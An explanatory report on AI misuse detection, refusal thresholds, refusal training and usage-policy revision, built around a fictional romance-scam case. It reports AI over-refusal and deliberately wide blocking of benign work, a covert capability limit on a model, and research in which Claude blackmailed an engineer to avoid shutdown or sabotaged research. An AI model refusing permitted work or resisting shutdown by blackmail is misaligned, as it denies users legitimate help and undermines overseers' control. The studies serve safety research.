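Even when the average false positive rate is low, a small group of users can face a much higher one. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 concerns virology, and half of the 5,000 daily false flags fall on these 10,000 exchanges. The overall rate is still 0.05 percent, but virologists lose a quarter of their answers. A provider should therefore measure false positives separately for the professions whose requests are most likely to resemble those of attackers.

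### Adding up evidence over an account

One flag with a precision of 1.8 percent is weak evidence of abuse, but several on the same account can be strong evidence. In the running example, an abusive exchange is 1,800 times as likely as a legitimate one to be flagged (0.9 / 0.0005). Suppose 1 in 100,000 accounts is used only for abuse. One flag then raises the probability that an account is abusive to 1.8 percent. A second flag, if independent of the first, would multiply the odds by another 1,800 and raise the probability to 97 percent.

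But flags on the same account are rarely independent, because whatever caused the first false alarm usually persists. A virologist flagged for asking about viruses, for example, will keep asking about them. Suppose a legitimate user who has drawn one flag has a 20 percent chance of drawing another on the next exchange. The second flag then multiplies the odds of abuse by only 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, and the probability of abuse reaches 7.5 percent instead of the 97 percent it would reach if the flags were independent.

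Agreement between classifiers can mislead in the same way. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two language-model classifiers gave attacks more similar scores than the probe and a language model did. This helps explain why adding the probe improved results more than adding another language model.

Heavy use also produces flags. At a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, someone with 10,000 legitimate exchanges can expect five. A rule that suspends accounts after five flags would catch the busiest customers first, so the provider should compare the count with the volume of use. It should also give more weight to evidence of different kinds. In the romance-scam case, the shared payment card and the contradictory stories about Daniel's daughter are much stronger evidence than one more flag on an affectionate message would be. The most reliable guide is the share of accounts with a similar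 pattern that staff have reviewed and found to be abusive.

Providers also have to decide how long to wait before acting on signals of abuse. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, while ignoring all signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Similarly, when an account has recently made many risky-looking cybersecurity or biology requests, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on all its requests, whatever the subject. It tells users that a notice about these checks doesn't by itself mean they broke a rule.

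The total has to cover only one person's requests, because a business or reseller account can carry requests from thousands of end users. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a business sends a separate identifier for each end user, only the user concerned may lose access, after warnings and human review. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access.

### Matching the response to the evidence

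The provider needs a separate threshold for each response to a flag.

| Response | Effect on a legitimate user | Evidence that can justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | Almost none, if the log is secure | Any flag |
| Send the exchange to a reviewer | A stranger reads it | A score among the highest that staff have time to read |
| Run extra checks or limit the account | Delays or lost features | Several recent flags, compared with the volume of use |
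| Answer with a weaker model | A less capable answer | A flag in a field where the stronger model adds dangerous ability |
| Refuse | No answer | A moderate score for severe harm, or a high one for lesser harm |
| Ban | Loss of the account | Reviewed evidence from the account's history |

Let C be the damage done by wrongly acting against a legitimate user and H the harm prevented by acting against an abuser. Acting does more good than damage when the probability of abuse, P, satisfies PH > (1 − P)C, or P > C / (C + H). If H is 100 times C, the break-even point is about 1 percent, and refusing every flagged exchange in the running example would be justified despite a precision of 1.8 percent. If H is only 20 times C, the break-even point is 4.8 percent, and the refusals would do more damage than good. Nobody can measure C and H precisely, and providers may underestimate C because most of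 the damage falls on their users.

Reviewer time sets a separate limit. Ten people who each check 96 flags a day, at five minutes per flag, can cover 960 of the 5,090. The provider can raise the threshold for review until about 960 exchanges a day, or 0.0096 percent of traffic, exceed it, and leave the other flagged exchanges to automatic responses. Staff have to measure the lost recall on known cases, because it can't be calculated from review capacity alone.

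OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, describes a graduated response to flagged sessions. They receive deeper automated analysis, and some high-risk cases also receive human review. Depending on the signs of harm and intent, OpenAI may warn the user, restrict access to advanced cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. People who often need those capabilities for legitimate work can verify their identity to keep them.

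Claude Fable 5, released by Anthropic on 9 June 2026, is an example of setting thresholds when the feared harm is very large. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign, and that this "safety margin" is much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses such as ransomware and, for now, high-risk work that professionals also do, such as penetration testing. They allow much low-risk work but block a large fraction of it. Benign tasks such as debugging should pass, though some are blocked because of the margin.

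When a classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead. This lowers C, because most users still get some help. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5 percent of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 percent for Constitutional Classifiers++, since a session can contain many exchanges and the Fable 5 safeguards cover far more subjects. It could still mean that a substantial number of users notice the safeguards.

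Fixing one reported weakness can widen the margin further. After Amazon researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company says the new version also flags more benign requests in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic accepted this even though its tests showed that much weaker models could do what the technique had unlocked. H in the break-even rule was therefore small, and the case for the extra false alarms depends on the worry that a variant of the technique might unlock something worse.

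In biology, Anthropic first blocked almost everything and then improved the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution to set out benign uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced them, but would have let more of the dangerous requests through. Anthropic says it verified that the retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for recall. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than people asking about their lab results.

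### Complaints from legitimate users

Security researchers objected to Fable 5 within a day of its release. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Programmers had already reported similar trouble with OpenAI's Codex. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) cites dozens of complaints about false alarms, including one from a user reorganising their own software's interface code. Repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to a weaker model. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer traces the problem to a tool for exporting customer records from their own service.

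Such reports can't show how often false alarms occur, because people whose requests go through have no reason to post. They do show which kinds of work the safeguards mistake for abuse, so they are a good source of benign examples that resemble abuse for the next training set.

*When AI safety blocks vaccine research* raises a harder objection by asking what a refusal achieves if another model will help. One model refused its author, a vaccine researcher, who then got help from DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In the break-even formula, H counts only harm that the refusal prevents. If another model gives the same answer, H is close to zero, and the refusal mainly delays the researcher. Anthropic applies this reasoning to software vulnerabilities, and aims to block Fable 5 from finding one only if other widely available models would miss it. But the argument is weaker when the provider's model is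 much more capable than its rivals, or when the other model would give an attacker worse instructions.

Hidden safeguards make it harder to set thresholds because the people they wrongly affect don't know to report it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research and reversed the policy after accusations of sabotage. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It called its decision to hide the limits "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic now tells users when it switches models. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that files, search results and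 other material the user didn't write can also cause a switch.

### Bans and appeals

Bans are the only response for which Anthropic regularly publishes error figures, in its transparency reports and most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
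| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The number of mistaken bans in the first half of 2026 was between 42,000, or 0.4 percent of all bans, and about 1.2 million. The lower figure assumes that everyone with a good case appealed and won. The upper figure assumes that bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as the others, and it is probably much too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The range is too wide to help much in choosing a threshold. Because the totals cover bans for all reasons, they also can't be used to calculate the precision of any one classifier.

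For comparison, the European Commission reports that online platforms in the EU reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. Those decisions cover posts as well as accounts, and platforms may remove a post on weaker evidence than an AI provider needs to ban an account. Anthropic's lower rate could reflect more accurate decisions or stricter review of appeals.

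A provider could narrow the range by having a second team review a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. If 12 of 1,000 were wrong, the estimate would be about 137,000 mistaken bans out of 11.4 million, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 70,000 to 240,000. Separate samples for each ban reason and each classifier would show which thresholds to raise.

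## Training the assistant to refuse for the right reasons

A classifier can only stop an exchange or let it continue, but the assistant can also ask what a message is for, answer part of a request, or decline and explain why. In the romance-scam case, the assistant wrote 22 of the 34 requests for money, so the provider has reason to change how it answers. But it could not have avoided all 22. Suppose reviewers who see only the conversation recognise nine of them as fraud. Those nine are errors of judgement that training can address. In the other 13, nothing in the text distinguished the scammer from someone asking a partner to help with a bill.

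### From a case to a training example

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, staff write or select a good reply to each request, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. Preference training uses two replies to the same request and teaches the model to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader (usually another model) scores them against written criteria, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

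A case file contains requests, but few of the replies the assistant should have given. The 22 scam messages can serve as the worse replies in preference pairs, but someone has to write the better ones. Staff should store the worse and better replies separately, because mixing them up would train the assistant to write scams.

Refusal training takes longer than a classifier update and is hard to undo, because the effect of each example spreads across the weights that hold everything else the assistant has learned. Removing that effect usually requires another training run or a return to an older model that lacks other improvements. Mistakes also spread further, because the assistant uses the same weights to answer questions on every subject.

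Training is still worthwhile when several campaigns have exploited the same error of judgement and a partial answer or a question would serve users better than a block. The provider can often try the lesson in the system prompt first, since staff can withdraw a faulty instruction the same day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model gave harmless replies to 94.67 percent of clearly harmful requests without a system prompt and 99.53 percent with the prompt from Anthropic's consumer app. Refusals of benign requests on sensitive subjects rose only from zero to 0.34 percent. But businesses that build on the model supply their own prompts, so the lesson may reach their users only through training.

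### Refusals triggered by harmless words

A model may refuse a harmless prompt because it looks like a violent one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a Python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts designed to resemble unsafe requests, which can expose problems that ordinary tests miss. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined two defences that refused fewer than 1 percent of questions in science, mathematics and programming but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

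XSTest is now almost too easy for current models. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six production models thousands of prompts from public benchmarks in August 2026. The table shows how often the models refused prompts that the benchmarks' creators had labelled harmless. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models agreed.

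| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 refused 0.09 percent of benign requests on sensitive subjects, but 15.7 percent of the harder FalseReject prompts. A provider that checks a new version only against easy prompts may miss an increase in over-refusal.

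The table leaves out requests that a classifier blocked. For Opus 5, these made up another 17.4 percent of OR-Bench-Hard and 13.0 percent of FalseReject. Across all of Jordan's prompts, including the harmful ones, the classifier caused half of the model's refusals. Retraining the assistant would not have changed those, so staff need to know which safeguard caused a refusal before they try to fix it.

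Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced mistaken refusals to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. One of their examples is a request for instructions on breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office. A model trained to refuse it may learn to associate refusal with offices, documents and the words "explain the steps", as well as with theft. The researchers had a language model remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest, which turned the example into a question about retrieving the documents legally.

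They fine-tuned a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers, using the formula

total loss = α × loss on harmful requests + (1 − α) × loss on harmless requests,

where the loss measures how far the model is from giving the desired reply. With α at 0.2, most of the weight was on the harmless requests. Even so, refusals of the cleaned-up requests rose from under 4 percent before training to 71 percent after it. When the researchers rewrote these requests to resemble the originals only loosely, the model refused 45 percent.

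Xue and colleagues then compared two sets of harmless training examples, one with about 22,000 general instructions and the other with 248 examples based on the cleaned-up requests. They started with a version of Llama 3 that had its refusals largely removed.

| Measure | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
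| Mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database tasks refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

No provider would release an assistant that refuses 96 percent of mathematics problems, so this set-up is much harsher than production training. The results still suggest that a few matched examples can prevent more mistaken refusals than thousands of unrelated ones. The matched examples also made the model less safe, more so under reinforcement learning, where it answered 25 percent of the same harmful requests when trained with matched examples and 8 percent when trained with general ones.

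The exact figures are uncertain because Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Jordan found that a similar method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 33 percent, compared with 21 percent from judges, and Opus 5 a rate of 7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent from judges. The harmful test requests came from general collections, so the experiment doesn't show how the training would affect a model's response to an unfamiliar kind of abuse.

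Ordinary safety training has a similar but smaller effect. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), it raised complete refusals from 26 to 40 percent on one set of hard but harmless prompts and from 3 to 12 percent on another. Learning from surface features also weakens protection, since refusals learned on one phrasing of a request have failed when the request was simply reworded.

### From refusing requests to judging replies

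WildTeaming, a 2024 project, is one of several attempts to teach assistants a more general basis for refusing. It collected jailbreak tactics from real chat logs and used them to write both harmful and harmless training prompts, so that a model would not treat an elaborate role-play as a reason to refuse. This method trains the assistant on matched pairs like those used for classifiers, and it has the same limit, because the pairs can teach only the distinctions that someone put into them.

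Rule-based rewards, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, break a policy into clauses and score replies against each one during reinforcement learning. For the romance scam, one clause might be that the reply contains no message ready to send to a victim, and another that it doesn't accuse the user without evidence. Staff can then see why a reply scored badly. But the assistant learns only what the clauses cover, so a reply can satisfy all of them and still help the scammer in a way nobody anticipated.

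Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in December 2024 and used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches a model to reason about the policy before answering. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure. Staff add the relevant policy to a prompt, and a reasoning model reasons through the prompt and answers it. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. Each training example then pairs the original prompt, without the policy, with the reasoning and the answer, so the assistant learns to apply the policy without seeing it in the prompt.

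However, the assistant still had to either comply or refuse, and its choice depended heavily on how the user's intent came across. For example, o3 fully answered a question about igniting a fireworks composition at a distance when it read like an engineering exercise, but refused a request for the same details that sounded more suspicious. Answering either request was equally dangerous because the danger came from the details in the answer.

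OpenAI's next method, safe completions, judges the reply instead. It teaches the assistant to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how well the reply keeps to the policy (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

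r = h × s.

Suppose a scammer asks for a message about a customs fee, and the grader multiplies each reply's helpfulness and safety scores to get its reward. The finished message might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, giving 0.1. A reply that declines, says that the message would deceive its reader, and offers to help with an honest one might score 0.6 and 1, giving 0.6. If the grader added the scores instead, the scam message would get 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would only slightly favor the refusal. Even with multiplication, though, a very useful reply with a minor violation might score 0.9 and 0.5, giving 0.45, which is more than the bare refusal gets. Training will therefore favor some borderline answers unless better safe replies are available.

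To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model gave safer replies than the refusal model to dual-use requests. The two models were about equally safe on benign and malicious requests overall, though the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. External reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models on 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30 percent.

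The production models showed larger differences. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, automated reviewers judged 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training. In the matched pair, safety on these prompts was unchanged and helpfulness rose by about half a point on a four-point scale. These comparisons cover the usual policy categories, and none tested a kind of abuse deliberately left out of training, so they can't show whether the assistant learned a principle that extends to new abuse.

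Training can also penalise over-refusal directly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores replies to harmless prompts by averaging a general helpfulness score with a judge's verdict on whether the assistant refused. It also grades replies on a five-level refusal scale, from a direct answer to a reply that rejects even safe related requests or scolds the user. Declining the exact request but offering a useful alternative is level two. This scale would help in the scam case, where a yes-or-no measure would count such a reply the same as ending the conversation.

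Safe completions work best where the danger increases with the detail, as in biology. But a loving message in a romance scam contains nothing dangerous at any level of detail. It does harm only because the writer is deceiving the reader, so the assistant has to understand why the deception is wrong and find evidence of it in the conversation.

### Training on reasons as well as behaviour

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model generalises better when its training examples include good reasons. They were studying a different problem, the model's own misconduct as an agent. In earlier fictional tests, Claude had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The new experiments measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in scenarios that tested for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

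The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the misconduct rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then produced new replies to such scenarios by telling the assistant to consider ethics, honesty and human oversight, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant still acted correctly in the new replies, but more often explained why. Training on these replies reduced misconduct to about 3 percent, and a larger dataset of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent.

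Training on conversations very different from the tests worked just as well, with only 3 million tokens. In each conversation, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, with no tools and no opportunity to misbehave. A version of Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it to fit the company's constitution for Claude. This constitution describes the model's values and character and is separate from the lists behind the Constitutional Classifiers. Without the rewriting step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent. The model trained on advice also did best on the overall measure of misbehaviour in a broader set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios close to the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

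The evidence that this generalises is stronger than for the other methods, because the training and the tests were deliberately different. But a model considering blackmail already has the relevant facts, whereas a model helping a scammer may not have been told that there is a victim. Better reasoning can help it notice clues and ask sensible questions, but can't supply facts missing from the conversation. The experiments also mainly used Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized models, and the researchers don't fully understand why some of the methods worked.

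Providers should put more effort into improving the replies than into adding examples. Filtering replies with Anthropic's existing preference model, which scored answers for reinforcement learning, worked even less well than the first filter. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in these scenarios. A grader that can't tell a scammer from a novelist will train the assistant to make the same mistake. For narrow problems such as a particular jailbreak, however, the researchers consider it sensible to train directly on examples of the problem.

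Anthropic's general training has also moved in this direction. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes a new constitution meant to teach Claude how to think as well as what to do. In experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

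Training on reasoning is not a complete solution. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and preference training on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. It tested whether each method produced refusals that don't depend on a few fragile parts of the model, safety gains that don't reduce general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. No method achieved all three. Easy correction matters when a provider trains on misuse cases, because it will sometimes discover that it drew the wrong lesson from one.

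### Requests that are harmless on their own

In 256 transcripts, the romance scammers asked only for affectionate replies or translations. Training the assistant to refuse these requests would cause the same problem as labelling them as fraud to train a classifier, because all the assistant could learn from them is to refuse affection.

Suppose the assistant receives 20,000 requests for loving messages a day, and 20 come from scammers. If training made it refuse half of all such requests, it would turn away 10 from scammers, who could write the messages themselves, and 9,990 from people with honest reasons. These transcripts are better suited to account-level detection than to refusal training.

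A more useful training example includes the conversation up to the point where a reader who hasn't seen the case file would object. The assistant answers the earlier requests normally and declines when the user reveals the deception. If the conversation never reaches that point, staff should leave it out of the refusal data. Outside testers working for Anthropic likewise split some forbidden cybersecurity tasks into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually.

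Anthropic tests Claude in simulated conversations where a user starts with ordinary work and gradually reveals a plan for a covert influence campaign. Fable 5.1 helped with legitimate campaign messages but declined to produce a coordinated posting schedule and fake account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. In other long conversations, it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or agreed to something it had already refused. Training examples should therefore continue after a refusal, with the user rephrasing the request and the assistant keeping to its decision unless new information changes the situation.

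They should also include tools. A scammer may use the assistant as an agent that sends messages itself. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models still recognise harmful requests in that setting, but this recognition leads less reliably to refusal. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone asks the model to use it. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat-based safety training, behaviour in their agent tests improved faster, even though the training tasks never required the tools.

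### Broad effects of narrow training

Training a model on a small set of examples can change its behaviour far outside the subject of those examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts how researchers discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and the models began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. This effect is called emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The models had apparently learned from the purpose of the code as well as from the code itself.

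The 2026 work links the effect to a pattern of internal activity that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data share. Suppressing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the problem worse, so a provider should not assume that a few bad examples are harmless in a varied dataset.

Other work casts doubt on how stable the effect is, and researchers still disagree about its cause. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow training, but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but differences in reply length turned out to explain most of the recovery. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven across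 test questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from a simpler side effect, in which fine-tuning just makes a model less likely to refuse, and notes that different training data lead to different kinds of misconduct.

These experiments give staff more reason to keep the 22 scam messages out of the preferred replies. They don't show that examples of good refusals would make an assistant malicious, because they mostly trained models on bad behaviour. Staff should also keep the educational purpose clear in benign examples, such as a fraud trainer's request for a sample scam with the warning signs marked, because the scam text on its own could teach the wrong lesson. They should vary the length of both refusals and helpful answers so that the assistant doesn't learn to associate caution with brevity.

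### What to teach the assistant about romance scams

For the fictional case, staff can write specific replies that apply the principle. The assistant should not help someone deceive a real person for money, but it should help people who write about scams, study them or fear they are being scammed.

| Situation | Preferred reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants a loving answer to a pasted message and gives no other relevant information | Write it | Most people who ask this are honest |
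| The user wants a dating profile with an invented job and a dead wife | Ask whether it is for a story or a real dating site | The answer determines whether anyone will be deceived |
| A self-described fraud trainer wants a reusable message about a customs fee, with blanks for the target's details | Explain the trick and give an example with the warning signs marked, but no blank template | A trainer can teach from the example, and a scammer can't send it as it is |
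| The user wants a request for a loan translated and says the reader must not learn that several people write as "Daniel" | Decline the translation and explain that the message would deceive its reader | The user has stated the deception |
| The user asks whether to believe a message about a hospital bill | Help fully, point out the warning signs and suggest ways to check the story | The user may be the intended victim |

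Asking helps only if the assistant can use the answer. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether models become helpful again once a user explains a harmless purpose, and cites earlier findings that models often fail to use such context. But scammers can also claim a harmless purpose, as the actor who invented a hacking competition did with Gemini, so the assistant should fit what it writes to the purpose the user gives. If the user says the profile is for a novel, the assistant can write a scene in which the reader sees both Daniel's profile and his real life. A novelist could use that scene as written, but a scammer would have to rework it. If the user then asks for the profile alone, formatted for a named dating site, the assistant has good reason to doubt the story.

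Each preferred reply should give the user its reason in a sentence or two. A reply such as "I can't translate this, because she would be sending money to someone who doesn't exist" connects the refusal to the deception, whereas "I can't help with scams" teaches the assistant little and insults an honest user. Some of the people who write these messages may be working under threat, so a refusal in a clear case could also mention where victims of forced labour can get help.

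The training examples should cover more than this group's methods. They should include fake investments, invented lawyers and other deceptions that the assistant should refuse for the same reason, even though they use mostly different words. Staff can leave one of these out of training and test whether the assistant still refuses it. If it refuses to write a customs-fee scam but writes the pitch for a fake investment, it has probably learned to recognize a particular scam rather than the reason for refusing it.

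## Revising usage policy after a case

The classifier's labels and the assistant's preferred replies both depend on the provider's written rules, so changing the rules affects every other safeguard. Many confirmed cases give no reason to change them.

### When a case calls for new wording

Often the rule was clear but enforcement failed. Anthropic's policy forbids bots that claim to be human and requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI. An operator who copied the dating-app network today would break both rules. Adding a third would give staff another rule to cite, but it wouldn't help them find the next network sooner.

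Sometimes the rule was right and the case was an outlier. Suppose a verified fraud-training company has an exemption that lets it generate sample scams, and one employee uses its account to run a real one. The provider should ban the employee and speak to the company. Withdrawing the exemption would punish every other fraud-training company for misuse that may never happen again.

New policy text helps when reviewers with the same evidence disagree about whether a rule applies, or agree that something is harmful but can't find a rule against it. Anthropic added a missing rule in November 2026, when it first prohibited sustained and needless cruelty toward its models. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Verge, says the rule doesn't cover ordinary complaints, dark themes in fiction, or model testing. Anthropic mainly enforces it by ending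 the conversation.

### Questions to settle before changing a rule

Staff should first count independent cases. The 12 romance-scam accounts belong to one group, so they count once. The four earlier romance-scam campaigns bring the total to five, which is enough to show that a problem with the policy's wording isn't limited to one group. The provider should wait for fewer cases before revising the policy when the harm is more severe.

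Staff also need to know which legitimate users the new wording would catch. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 percent of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 percent broke the company's election rules. A ban on all election-related requests would therefore catch about 250 legitimate conversations for every violation. Because 0.002 percent of 250,000 is only five conversations, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 110 to 790 legitimate conversations per violation.

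Finally, reviewers have to be able to apply the wording consistently. Raw agreement is misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers read 200 borderline transcripts, each marks 20 as violations, and only 8 of those are the same. They agree on 176 transcripts, or 88 percent, but two people who each marked a random tenth would agree on 82 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

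A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so this draft needs more work. The next version should go to reviewers who had no part in writing it, because its authors already know what they meant.

### Revisions that cite observed misuse

Anthropic has twice cited misuse of Claude as a reason for new policy text. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) refers to the malware and cyberattacks described in the company's March 2025 threat report. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) refers to influence operations, weapons development and surveillance observed over the previous year.

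| Subject and date in force | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion, September 2025 | No section of its own | A section listing prohibited attacks on computers, networks and infrastructure |
| Deceptive campaigns, November 2026 | Rules scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation | One section for political and commercial deception, which also covers building the tools for it |
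| Weapons, November 2026 | A ban on weapons development | The ban also names software and components that operate weapons, and arming drones or other vehicles |
| Surveillance, November 2026 | Restrictions on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring | The ban names tracking people without consent, live or through data already collected, and improving surveillance tools |

Most of the 2026 changes clarify existing rules. The fake news sites and accounts in Anthropic's cases broke the old policy too, but an investigator had to combine four sections to show it. The new section also covers a method that the old headings didn't suggest. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) describes this addition as a ban on networks of fake sites planted to influence search engines and AI answers. A company that praises its own product through ten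 supposedly independent review sites now breaks an explicit rule, even if it has no political aim.

Evidence about use can also justify a narrower rule. Anthropic once prohibited all lobbying and campaign content because it didn't know how AI-generated text would affect elections. Users told the company that the ban also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. In 2025 it limited the ban to uses that are deceptive or disruptive or that target voters. In 2026, according to Rijo, it also dropped the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting.

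OpenAI gives less explanation for changes to its public rules. Its *Usage policies* (2025) prohibits automating high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, replaces "decisions" with "actions" and specifies that these include transactions and submissions. It also requires approval for services that resell direct access to OpenAI's models. The changelog doesn't connect either change to a case, so outsiders can't judge whether the new wording fits the problem.

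### Reporting users to the police

OpenAI's rules for reporting users are separate from its usage policy because they tell staff what to do after they find a violation. The rules came under scrutiny after the 10 February 2026 attack on a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people and wounded 27, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Van Dort (2026) recounts in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that an automated system had flagged the user's descriptions of gun violence, and that about a dozen employees reviewed them before the company decided not to tell the police. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning". The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT, because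 the attacker had a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after the attacker's name became public.

TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI's earlier threshold, "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Under the revised criteria, staff look for an imminent and credible risk, and can find one even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O’Leary says OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

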